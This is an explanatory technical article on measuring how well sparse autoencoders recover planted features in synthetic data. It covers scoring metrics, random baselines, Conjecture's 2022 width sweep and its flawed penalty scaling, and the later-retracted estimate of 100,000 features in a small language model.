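# Dictionary Size and Random Seeds in Tests of Sparse Autoencoders with a Known Number of Features

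## Planted features and how recovery is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against a known set. So they also train SAEs on artificial data built from a chosen number of features, and count how many the SAE finds. These tests bear on two open questions. The first is whether the way recovery changes with the size of the SAE could reveal how many features a real model has. The second is what it means when two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features.

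### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts, so an entry does not necessarily stand for one concept.

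The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that features are directions in activation space, not necessarily aligned with single neurons, and that the model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more if they may overlap a little, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) point out in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

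Superposition also makes the features hard to recover. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features add up to the same activation vector. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any input, narrows the choice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 920 dimensions are enough to identify which 100 of a million features are active, provided the feature directions are known. An SAE's task is harder because it must also find the directions.

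### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result is a list of L numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ + c

Here wⱼ is latent j's direction, and c is another bias. Together, the directions form the SAE's dictionary, and L is its width. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the input and its copy. If L exceeds the number of dimensions, an SAE can copy its input very well with hundreds of latents active at once, none of which has an interpretable direction. So every design includes a constraint or penalty that favours few active latents.

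The oldest design adds an L1 penalty, which is a charge on the total activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

A larger λ gives sparser codes and less accurate reconstructions. Training could lower the penalty without making the codes sparser by shrinking the zⱼ and lengthening the wⱼ, so Cunningham and colleagues fix every dictionary direction at length one. The penalty also makes latents underestimate feature strength, which is harder to prevent. If a single feature is active with strength s and the SAE has exactly the right direction for it, the loss is (s − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, so the latent is too small by λ/2 even though its direction is correct.

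TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values on each input. BatchTopK SAEs make the same selection over a whole batch of inputs, so that the average is k but a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. Several other variants turn up in the experiments:

- JumpReLU SAEs learn an activation threshold for their latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.
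- Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.

Every SAE has an L0, the average number of latents active per input. Researchers set it directly in a TopK SAE, but only indirectly, through the choice of λ, in an L1 SAE.

### Data with a known answer

The synthetic data follow the superposition hypothesis to the letter. Each artificial activation is

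x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, for i = 1 to N, with only a few aᵢ different from zero.

The dᵢ are the planted features, N is the planted count, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i in that sample. Typically the experimenter draws the dᵢ as random directions in h-dimensional space and keeps them fixed. For each sample, a random draw determines which features fire and how strongly. The equation has the same form as the SAE's decoder, so a perfect SAE would learn the dᵢ in arbitrary order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe this as a lower-bound test in *SynthSAEBench*. An SAE that fails on data built to its own assumptions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, since real activations may break those assumptions.

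The experimenter chooses the planted count, the dimension, the L0 of the data and the firing frequency of each feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) plant 3,200 features and run two versions of the experiment. In one, every feature fires with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred. Both versions average 20 active features per sample, but in the second a rare feature may fire 20,000 times less often than a common one, so the SAE gets proportionally fewer examples of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also let features fire in correlated groups and hierarchies.

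The numbers of planted features and dimensions vary widely across published tests. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 features in 8 dimensions for its basic test, while *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions.

| Experiment | Planted count | Dimensions | Active per sample | Firing frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | equal |
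| Song and colleagues, basic test | 16 | 8 | 3 | equal |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | equal, or long-tailed |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 | 768 | 60 | equal, or long-tailed |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | long-tailed |

The width of an SAE (L) can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the number of planted features (N). Song and colleagues call these cases compressive, matched and redundant. A compressive SAE (L < N) cannot give every planted feature its own latent, however it is trained. At matched width (L = N), a perfect one-to-one match between latents and planted features is possible. A redundant SAE (L > N) has extra latents, which may die, duplicate a feature or represent something that was not planted. The number of features in a real model is unknown, so nobody can be certain which case applies.

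### Scoring a learned dictionary

The scores all start from the cosine between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which goes back to a 2022 experiment with 512 planted features, finds the nearest learned direction for each planted feature and averages the cosines:

MMCS (planted to learned) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

The comparison can also run from each learned direction to its nearest planted feature, with an average over L. The planted-to-learned version does not penalize useless extra latents, and the learned-to-planted version does not penalize missing features. In both versions, several directions may share the same nearest neighbour.

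The one-to-one matching score forbids that sharing. It pairs planted with learned directions so that each appears at most once, and takes the pairing with the highest total:

score = (1 / min(L, N)) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)|, summed over the pairs

The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with size, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all. Many papers take the absolute value of the cosine, as here, so that a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a feature counts as a match. Choi and colleagues use the plain cosine.

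A toy case with three perpendicular planted features e₁, e₂ and e₃ shows how far the scores can part. Suppose the SAE has learned e₁ twice, and has merged the other two features into one direction halfway between them. The cosines are:

| | w₁ = e₁ | w₂ = e₁ | w₃ = (e₂ + e₃)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| e₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

MMCS from planted to learned averages the largest entry in each row, which gives (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3 = 0.80. MMCS from learned to planted averages the largest entry in each column, giving (1 + 1 + 0.71)/3 = 0.90. The one-to-one score can use w₃ only once. It pairs e₁ with w₁ and e₂ with w₃, which leaves e₃ with the spare copy of e₁ at a cosine of 0, so the score is (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57. Both versions of MMCS give this dictionary a fairly high score even though it recovers only one of the three features intact.

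The one-to-one score can also mislead, because it divides by the size of the smaller set, whether that is the latents or the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 planted features. If every latent matched a different planted feature perfectly, the score would be 1.0, even though the SAE would cover only 25% of the features and miss the other 12,288. Dividing by the planted count would give 0.25. Song and colleagues report 0.75 for an SAE with 80 latents on 800 planted features. That score indicates that the latents are fairly accurate, but it doesn't account for the 90% or more of features that have no latent of their own. Dividing by the smaller set is a reasonable way to measure how clean the latents are, but it cannot show how many features are missing, so a curve of this score against width needs careful reading.

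An average can be the same whether half the features are found exactly or all of them are found badly, so some papers count the features whose best match passes a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues use a cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses 0.90, about 26 degrees, on 256 planted features. In one of its comparisons, at the best of five L1 penalties, the median feature's best match had a cosine of 0.727, but on average only 23 of the 256 features passed 0.90.

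### One abbreviation, two measurements

Papers often call the one-to-one score MCC, for mean correlation coefficient, but they compute MCC on different quantities. Song and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute it on decoder directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compute it on coefficients, checking whether a latent's activity rises and falls with the true aᵢ from sample to sample. Choi and colleagues use DCS (decoder cosine similarity) for directions and MCC for coefficients. O'Neill and colleagues apply a single MCC formula to both.

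An SAE's scores on directions and coefficients can disagree. In one test by Choi and colleagues, a ReLU SAE scored 0.98 on directions and 0.83 on coefficients. One reason, proved by O'Neill and colleagues, is that an encoder made of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity cannot infer every sparse code correctly, even where a better method could. An SAE may therefore have the right dictionary and still infer incorrectly which entries are active. On real activations, the two measures agree fairly well for close matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that, above a decoder cosine of 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other.

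### What chance alone would score

Even a dictionary of random directions scores above zero, because each planted feature has some nearest neighbour in it. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out how close such neighbours come. In h dimensions the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/h. For h = 256 a typical cosine is therefore about 1/16, or 0.06. But MMCS takes the largest of J such cosines, one for each direction in the dictionary, and the largest is near

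√(2 ln J / h).

For J = 512 and h = 256 this gives √(12.48/256), or about 0.22. The true average here is nearer 0.19, because the formula leaves out a small downward correction in the limit that Cai and colleagues derive. The formula is still a good guide. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions it gives 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured an average of about 0.15 between each planted feature and its closest neighbour, after a short procedure that pushed the features apart.

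The score expected by chance depends much more on the dimension than on the number of directions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the formula gives 0.40. It does not apply in 8 dimensions, because it holds only when ln J is small compared with h. Under the exact distribution in Cai and colleagues' paper, the nearest of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers that to roughly 0.6. In their 8-dimensional test, Song and colleagues report 0.97 for a TopK SAE, which is real recovery, and 0.63 for a standard SAE, which is close to what a random dictionary would get.

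The same scores can also compare two learned dictionaries, with the second dictionary in place of the planted set, and the same caution applies. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations, addresses this without a formula by matching two random dictionaries of the same size and reporting their score as a reference beside the learned dictionaries' score.

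## The 2022 size sweep with 512 planted features

Comparing learned dictionaries with each other can also help researchers choose an SAE's width when they have no planted set to check against. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested this and two other methods in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which also introduced MMCS. They planted 512 features, trained SAEs of many widths, and checked whether each method gave 512 as the number of features. The same methods gave much less clear results on a small language model.

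### The data and the autoencoder

Conjecture drew the 512 features as random directions in 256 dimensions. On average, 5 features fire in a sample, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no added noise. The superposition is fairly mild, because with five features active, random overlaps between directions shift the signal along any other feature's direction by about 0.08 either way, compared with an average strength of 0.5.

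To set the firing probabilities, Conjecture drew a sample from a 512-dimensional normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each entry to a number between 0 and 1 using the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It then made these numbers decay exponentially with the feature's index, so that earlier features fire more often than later ones. Finally, it rescaled the numbers to give an average of 5 active features, which makes the mean firing probability 5/512, or just under 1%.

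The features' firing probabilities are correlated, but given those probabilities, each feature fires independently of the others. The sweep therefore doesn't test features that tend to fire together, which may be harder for an SAE to separate. Conjecture calls the features themselves correlated, but agreed in the comments when a reader pointed out that only the probabilities are.

The autoencoder is the L1 design, with a ReLU encoder, dictionary directions of length one and no decoder bias. Conjecture trained it with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001 and in batches of 256 samples. In the notation used so far, with h for the number of dimensions and L for the width, the loss is

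loss = (1/h) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/L) Σⱼ zⱼ

Here α is the L1 coefficient. The first term averages the squared error over the 256 dimensions. The second term averages the activity over the latents, which turned out to be a mistake.

### Recovery across penalties and widths

The first sweep varied the penalty coefficient α with the SAE at matched width. The SAE recovered the planted features well when α was between about 0.03 and about 0.3. Too many latents were active below that range, and too few above it.

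These coefficients are easier to interpret if the whole loss is multiplied by h, which gives ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ with λ = αh/L. At matched width, λ is half of α, so the good range runs from 0.015 to 0.15. When a feature is active alone, a latent with exactly the right direction underestimates its strength by λ/2, which is 0.0075 at the bottom of the range and 0.075 at the top. At the top, the latent also outputs zero whenever the feature's strength is below 0.075, which happens in 7.5% of the feature's firings. These errors don't affect MMCS, because it compares only directions.

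The second sweep varied the width. Recovery was almost complete for SAEs with 512 to 4,096 latents, or 1 to 8 times the number of planted features. MMCS fell slowly as the width grew, both within that range and beyond it. Chance cannot explain the fall, because a random dictionary's expected score rises slightly with size, from about 0.19 at 512 directions to about 0.23 at 4,096.

Conjecture was optimistic about this result because someone who doesn't know the number of features could choose a dictionary that is big enough. However, this version of MMCS doesn't penalize extra latents, so an SAE with 4,096 latents can score close to 1 even if 3,584 of them are dead, are duplicates or point in meaningless directions. The sweep shows that the large dictionary contains the planted features, but a researcher with a real model would still have to work out which latents they are.

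When Conjecture varied the dictionary width and the penalty coefficient together, larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, so the two settings have to be tuned jointly. Conjecture suggested that this interaction might have caused the slow fall in MMCS.

It also tested replacing the L1 penalty with noise. A denoising autoencoder receives corrupted inputs and learns to output clean ones. With the right amount of noise, this also recovered the planted features, in a simpler dataset where all features fired equally often. But the workable range was narrower for noise levels than for L1 coefficients, and MMCS was usually very slightly worse.

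### The penalty that weakened with width

Suppose an SAE has learned all the planted features. A typical sample has five active features with an average strength of 0.5, so the total activity Σⱼ zⱼ is about 2.5, however many unused latents the SAE has. Dividing that total by the number of latents, L, makes the penalty one-eighth as large with 4,096 latents as with 512. A coefficient of 0.8 with 4,096 latents therefore penalizes each latent as much as a coefficient of 0.1 does with 512.

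Soon after the report came out, one reader suspected that the loss contained a division by dictionary size. The coefficient at which the penalty became too strong followed a clean power law in dictionary size, and the reader couldn't see why adding useless entries would otherwise change it. The reply confirmed the division and defended it as a practical way to keep the strength of the sparsity term from changing wildly with dictionary size. Sharkey later changed his mind, and in a retrospective comment on the Conjecture report he called the choice "pretty silly", because with a fixed number of underlying features the total penalty should not weaken as the dictionary grows. He credited Logan Smith with finding the problem during the work that became Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

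The flaw explains the part of the interaction in which the best α rises in proportion to the width. If a single value of λ = α/L suited every width, the best α would have to double each time the width doubled to cancel the division. The flaw may also account for some of the slow fall in MMCS. If the good range of λ is the same at every width, λ drops below it at about 1,700 latents when α = 0.1 and at about 5,100 when α = 0.3. Any decline that remained with α/L held constant would be a real effect of width, but measuring it would require repeating the sweep with the penalty summed instead of averaged.

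The division can't explain the SAE's success with 512 latents, because at that fixed width it only rescales α. It also can't explain why SAEs with fewer than 512 latents fail.

### Three signs of the right width

Conjecture looked for signs in the SAEs themselves that researchers could use to choose the width and coefficient on real models. In this test, the target was a width of 512 and a coefficient between 0.03 and 0.3.

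An SAE with more latents than features doesn't need the extra ones. If two latents respond to the same planted feature, the better-aligned one reconstructs it with less activation, so the sparsity penalty tends to push the other towards zero. Once a ReLU latent stops activating on any input, it receives no gradient and stays dead.

Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 500 batches, or 128,000 samples. An average planted feature fires about 1,250 times in that many samples, so only a latent for an extremely rare feature would count as dead by accident. Dead latents almost never appeared in SAEs with 512 latents or fewer. They appeared in wider SAEs, and also when the coefficient was too high. Among SAEs with no dead latents, the one with the largest width and coefficient had exactly 512 latents and α = 0.177, which is inside the target. The division by L cannot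 have produced this result, since it reduced the penalty on wide SAEs and so made dead latents less likely there.

Low reconstruction loss alone doesn't show that a dictionary has recovered the planted features, because the loss is also low when the sparsity penalty is too weak. But as Conjecture raised the penalty coefficient, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly flat on a log scale for a while and then jumped. The penalty term also stayed roughly flat before dropping to zero. Conjecture called this flatness "loss stickiness", and MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped.

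To search over width as well, it took the logarithm of each loss, standardized both to the same scale and added them. The map of this sum showed clearly where the penalty became too strong, but was much less clear about the width. In principle, an SAE that is too small should have no flat stretch, because it loses some reconstruction accuracy with every gain in sparsity.

**Agreement with larger dictionaries.** The third sign is based on the idea that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two separately trained SAEs should agree most when both have found the true features. Conjecture measured the MMCS from each dictionary to every larger one. It considered four cases, which the table illustrates with idealized numbers.

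| Case | Smaller width | Larger width | What the smaller dictionary holds | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 512 | 512 | all 512 features | 1.00 |
| One too small | 256 | 512 | 256 mixtures of two features each | 0.71 |
| One too large | 512 | 1,024 | all 512 features | 1.00 |
| Both too large | 1,024 | 2,048 | 512 features and 512 dead latents | about 0.61 |

In the first case, both SAEs learn the same 512 directions. In the second, each latent of the smaller SAE points halfway between two features, and its nearest match in the larger SAE is one of those two features. In the third, the larger SAE has spare latents, but they don't affect the average, which covers only the smaller SAE's latents. In the last case, the smaller SAE also has spare latents, which lower the average. Half of its latents match perfectly, but the other half, if they died pointing in random directions, have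 nearest matches with a cosine similarity of only a little over 0.2. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller SAE has exactly 512 latents, and Conjecture found such a peak in its toy data at the right width and a good coefficient.

Both sides of the peak depend on assumptions about what an SAE of the wrong size learns. Conjecture notes that an SAE that is too small might learn only the most common features instead of mixtures. Each of its latents would then have an exact match in the larger dictionary, so its score would also be 1.00, and the peak would become a plateau ending at 512. Above 512, the score falls only if the spare latents don't match. If they stay alive and learn the same duplicates or mixtures in two training runs, agreement can stay high well past the true number of features.

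Dividing by the width affects this comparison too, because two SAEs with the same coefficient but different widths train under different effective penalties. This may lower their agreement for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

### Harder data, a replication and loss elbows

Two features per dimension is an easy case, as readers of the report objected. In early 2023 the same three researchers reran the toy experiment with eight features per dimension, which for 512 features means 64 dimensions. With five features active, that would double the typical interference from 0.08 to 0.16. They also replaced the exponential decay in firing probabilities with a power law. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, keep dead latents and agreement between dictionaries as signs but mark loss stickiness as "deprecated". According to a reply in the comments on the accompanying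 post, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, they did this because adding the two losses together was a poor way to combine them, and the combined map made it hard to tell full recovery from partial recovery. The reply adds that there was no theoretical reason for the change.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, but in June 2023 *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* announced a successful replication of the toy experiments, with public code. The post includes maps of MMCS with the true features, the number of dead latents, and agreement with larger dictionaries at the same L1 penalty. The replication was not fully independent, because Sharkey answered questions and Pierre Peigné supplied some of the code that generates the data. The post also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Together, these replications make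 it unlikely that a coding error in the original explains the toy results, but they do not test whether the signs would work on a different kind of data.

Tristan Hume, one of the Anthropic researchers who had been working on the same problem, described their results in a comment on the original report. They saw clear elbows in the loss on synthetic data, but none on real data. An elbow is a bend in the curve that could mark the right dictionary size. Their synthetic data were simpler than Conjecture's, with equal firing frequencies and no correlations. The elbows on synthetic data show that the method can work when the number of features is sharply defined. Real data may have produced none because the dictionaries were still too small, because real features vary too much in frequency to produce a sharp bend, or because real data have no single correct number of features.

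A few months later, the team's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (Anthropic, 2023) proposed a more principled way to locate the bend. A dictionary and its sparse codes together describe the data, and the method estimates how much information that description takes. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow sparser codes, which take less. Anthropic estimated both amounts by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and summing −log p over all entries, where p is the share of entries in that entry's bin.

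The team then planted sparse features in 32 dimensions, varied both the dictionary size and the L1 coefficient, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The best trade-offs came from dictionaries with exactly as many features as had been planted, which also had the best MMCS. The curves turned back on either side of that size, an effect the team called a "bounce". Anthropic argued that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

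These experiments used a classical dictionary-learning algorithm instead of an SAE. Anthropic had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings, but saw other reasons to prefer them.

### Why oversized dictionaries can work

An SAE with eight times too many latents would not obviously recover the planted features. Researchers had already studied the same question in dictionary learning, the older field of recovering a set of directions from sparse combinations of them. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) found in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* that a dictionary larger than the true one can recover the true directions better than one of the correct size.

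In their main example, they planted 70 directions in 50 dimensions and built each sample from 3 of them. They trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 directions on 300 samples, with 20 repetitions. They measured error as the average squared distance from each planted direction to its nearest learned one, ignoring sign. For directions of length one, this equals 2 × (1 − MMCS), with MMCS computed from absolute cosines, so the results are directly comparable with Conjecture's. The error fell at first as the dictionary grew past 70, then rose again because 300 samples were too few to train the larger dictionaries. The largest dictionary had more directions than there were samples, so it could have given every sample its own direction. With more training data, the rise began at a larger dictionary size.

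A dictionary of 70 directions could have fitted these data perfectly, since the planted one does. But training improves the dictionary step by step from a starting guess, and can get stuck. Sulam and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary has more starting directions, so it is more likely to have some near each planted direction. They tested this by taking the directions that had ended up most useful in a large dictionary, resetting them to their starting values, and training again with only those. Performance got worse, so good starting points don't fully explain the advantage of a larger dictionary. The surplus directions seem to help during training too.

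They also proved an upper limit on the recovery error, which combines the training error with a term that grows as √(hL log n / n), where n is the number of samples. The formula fits the observed trade-off, in which a larger dictionary helps as long as the number of samples grows with it, but it does not explain why training at the correct size gets stuck.

The surplus directions were also easy to identify. In a dictionary of 100, each learned direction was either very close to a planted one or clearly far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. Keeping the 70 most-used directions gave a better dictionary than training one of size 70 from the start. This step requires knowing the number 70, but Sulam and colleagues proposed a practical way to find an unknown dictionary size. They counted how often each dictionary used its least-used direction, and this count dropped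 sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than 70 directions. The drop appeared for several dimensions and sparsity levels. Conjecture's dead-latent sign, which came two years later and used a different algorithm, is very similar.

Most of these experiments used noiseless data. When Sulam and colleagues added noise, the advantage of a larger dictionary shrank steadily. In *Hiding Data Helps*, Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed that noise can be a problem even for a learner that has unlimited data and always finds the best codes using at most k directions per sample. They proved that if the data contain noise, some oversized dictionary achieves a lower loss than the true one while staying a definite distance from it. Its directions combine true ones, so using k of them amounts to using up to 2k true directions. This gets around the sparsity limit and lets the dictionary fit the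 noise.

The proof uses a dictionary whose size is at least on the order of the number of planted features squared times the dimension. For 512 features in 256 dimensions, that is about 67 million latents, ignoring constant factors, so the theorem doesn't contradict good recovery at 4,096. But a milder version of the problem appears at practical sizes. Chidambaram and colleagues compared the standard objective with one that hides part of each sample, computes the code from the visible part and scores the reconstruction on the hidden part. Fitting noise in the visible entries doesn't help predict the hidden ones. This masked objective recovered the planted directions better in all their experiments, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Conjecture's toy data had no noise, and real activations may well have some, so the toy sweep probably makes oversized dictionaries look safer than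 they are.

### Choosing a number of components by stability

Conjecture's third sign also has a long history in other fields. Biologists often use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of measurements as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The user must choose the number of components, K, and the result can depend on the random start. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used this dependence to test choices of K.

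They applied NMF to gene activity in tumour samples and assigned each sample to its strongest component. For each number of components K, they repeated this from many random starts, typically 20 to 100, and recorded how often each pair of samples ended up in the same group. If the grouping is stable, every pair is together either almost always or almost never. They summarized this stability in a single score and chose values of K just before the score began to fall.

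A later variant compares the components themselves. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* gives the formula for the dissimilarity of two runs:

diss = (1/2K) × (2K − Σⱼ maxₖ Cⱼₖ − Σₖ maxⱼ Cⱼₖ)

Here Cⱼₖ is the correlation between component j of one run and component k of the other. Each sum divided by K is an average best match, like MMCS but with correlations instead of cosines. The dissimilarity is therefore 1 minus the mean of these two averages, and the user picks the K with the lowest average dissimilarity over all pairs of runs. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* applies a method of this kind to 4,345 genes measured at 55,954 points in the mouse brain. The main difference from Conjecture's version is that these runs all have the same K, whereas Conjecture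 compared each dictionary with larger ones.

The biological examples also show that more than one number of groups can be stable. In a set of 38 leukaemia samples, Brunet and colleagues found stable groupings at K = 2, 3 and 4. Two components separated the two main types of leukaemia, and three also separated a pair of known subtypes. The fourth group was just as reproducible, but its biological meaning was unclear. In 34 samples of a childhood brain tumour, the groupings were stable at 2, 3 and 5 but not at 4 or 6. A subtype that pathologists can see under the microscope got its own group only at 5, so someone who stopped at the first stable value would have missed it. *Rank Suggestion in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses sensitivity to random starts to suggest several values of K to examine, rather than a single best one.

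## The estimate of 100,000 features in a small language model

In its 2022 report, Conjecture also tried its three signs of the right width (dead latents, flat stretches in the loss, and agreement with larger dictionaries) on a small language model, using SAEs with up to 102,400 latents. The model seemed to have more than 100,000 features, judging by one of these signs. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number.

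### The three signs on real activations

The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with six layers and 31 million parameters. Its main vector, called the residual stream, has 256 entries. In each layer, a block called the MLP expands this vector to 1,024 entries, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 256. Conjecture trained its SAEs on these 1,024 entries and presented the second layer's results as roughly typical.

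| Sign | Toy data with 512 features | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | appear above 512 latents | none, even with 102,400 latents |
| Combined loss | shows the right penalty, but is vague about width | sharp drop near 1,024 latents, flat region near 32,000, no clear peak |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries (MMCS) | peaks at 512 latents | never above about 0.4 |

The loss drops where the number of latents reaches the number of dimensions, so the drop may reflect the size of the space rather than the number of features. Conjecture thought the plot looked too different from the toy plot to support a confident choice of width.

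An agreement of 0.4 is better than chance. By the formula for random directions, two unrelated dictionaries in 1,024 dimensions would score about √(2 ln 102,400 / 1,024), or 0.15. The real baseline is probably higher, because MLP activations are mostly positive, and directions with mostly positive entries overlap more than random ones do. An average of 0.4 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that about 30% have perfect matches and the rest match only by chance. Conjecture saw a ridge of higher agreement, as in the toy data, but couldn't tell whether it ended before 102,400 latents.

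### From no dead latents to 100,000 features

The estimate is based only on the number of dead latents. If latents start to die only when they outnumber the features, as in the toy data, then a model whose SAE has 102,400 latents, none of them dead, must have more than 102,400 features. Conjecture divided 102,400 by the residual stream's 256 dimensions and got over 400 features per dimension. It noted that this much superposition is possible in principle, and that the model's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens is of a similar order of magnitude.

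Dividing by 256, the width of the residual stream, is debatable because the SAEs weren't trained on the residual stream. The estimate comes to 100 features per MLP dimension, and the MLP may compute features that the residual stream doesn't represent separately.

The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that a latent stays alive only if it has found a feature of its own. Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 3,000 batches, or 768,000 activation vectors, so a latent that fired once in that window counted as alive. All 102,400 latents could count as alive even if each input activated only 0.13 latents on average.

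The penalty was also weak in the widest SAEs. Because Conjecture divided it by the width, the penalty per unit of activity was one-hundredth as large in an SAE with 102,400 latents as in one with 1,024 latents and the same coefficient. An L1 penalty also does not reliably remove duplicates. If two latents with the same direction each carry half of a feature's strength, their total penalty is the same as for one latent carrying all of it.

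Training time could also affect the estimate. Latents can die during training, so an SAE stopped too early may have more live latents than it would end up with. Conjecture stored about 15 million activation vectors, and a feature that fires once in 100,000 inputs would appear in only about 150 of them.

The low agreement between dictionaries is also hard to explain if the SAEs were merely too small. Blends of two features would still score about 0.71, and the score would fall to 0.4 only with blends of about six.

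Conjecture called its evidence for the number "very weak" and listed several possible reasons why the language model looked so different from the toy data:

- The SAEs were still too small.
- Training had not converged, even though the losses had nearly stopped falling.
- A real feature may be a spread of directions, with no single correct one.
- Real activations may contain noise that makes features harder to learn.
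- The planted features could point anywhere, whereas MLP activations are usually positive.
- The toy data had only two features per dimension.
- The toy features may have had the wrong correlations, or firing frequencies that were too similar.

Only the first of these directly supports a count above 100,000. If the SAEs were undertrained or fitting noise, the number of live latents is weak evidence of the number of features. If a feature is a spread of directions, there may be no definite number of features.

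### A smaller model and a smaller number

In early 2023 the same researchers tried again with a much smaller transformer, with 16 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 in its MLP. They posted the results that April in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. This time the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the toy data. They "very, very tentatively" put the number of features in the third layer's MLP at 512 to 1,024. That is 8 to 16 per MLP dimension, compared with at least 100 in the earlier estimate.

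They also labelled some of the latents by hand, and estimated from these that about 600 would be easy to label. One latent fires on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and others fire on Greek letters or on units of time and distance. The slides by Sharkey and colleagues list 31 latents as a random sample. Six are labelled "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things, though most of these labels have a question mark. Another latent may be dead. Three respond to words for scores or upvotes, so it isn't obvious how many features to count.

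Sharkey and colleagues suspected that the earlier plots looked different because the SAEs were "severely undertrained". That is plausible, but the follow-up doesn't isolate the cause. They changed both the language model and the toy data, and either change could have brought the two sets of plots closer.

In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported reproducing the core results on a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Its SAEs found many more directions than the space has dimensions, and these directions had close matches in larger dictionaries. These results support superposition in tiny models, but not the figure of 100,000 features.

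In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey regretted giving a specific number, because he had the impression that many people read too much into it despite all the qualifications. He thought that leaving out either the number or the language model results could have prevented the misunderstanding. He strongly suspected that the SAEs on the language model were undertrained, but didn't offer a new estimate.

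### Features that split as the dictionary grows

Better training did not make it easier to identify the right dictionary width. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) described SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained at Anthropic on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-dimensional MLP of a one-layer transformer. That was more than 500 times as many vectors as Conjecture had stored.

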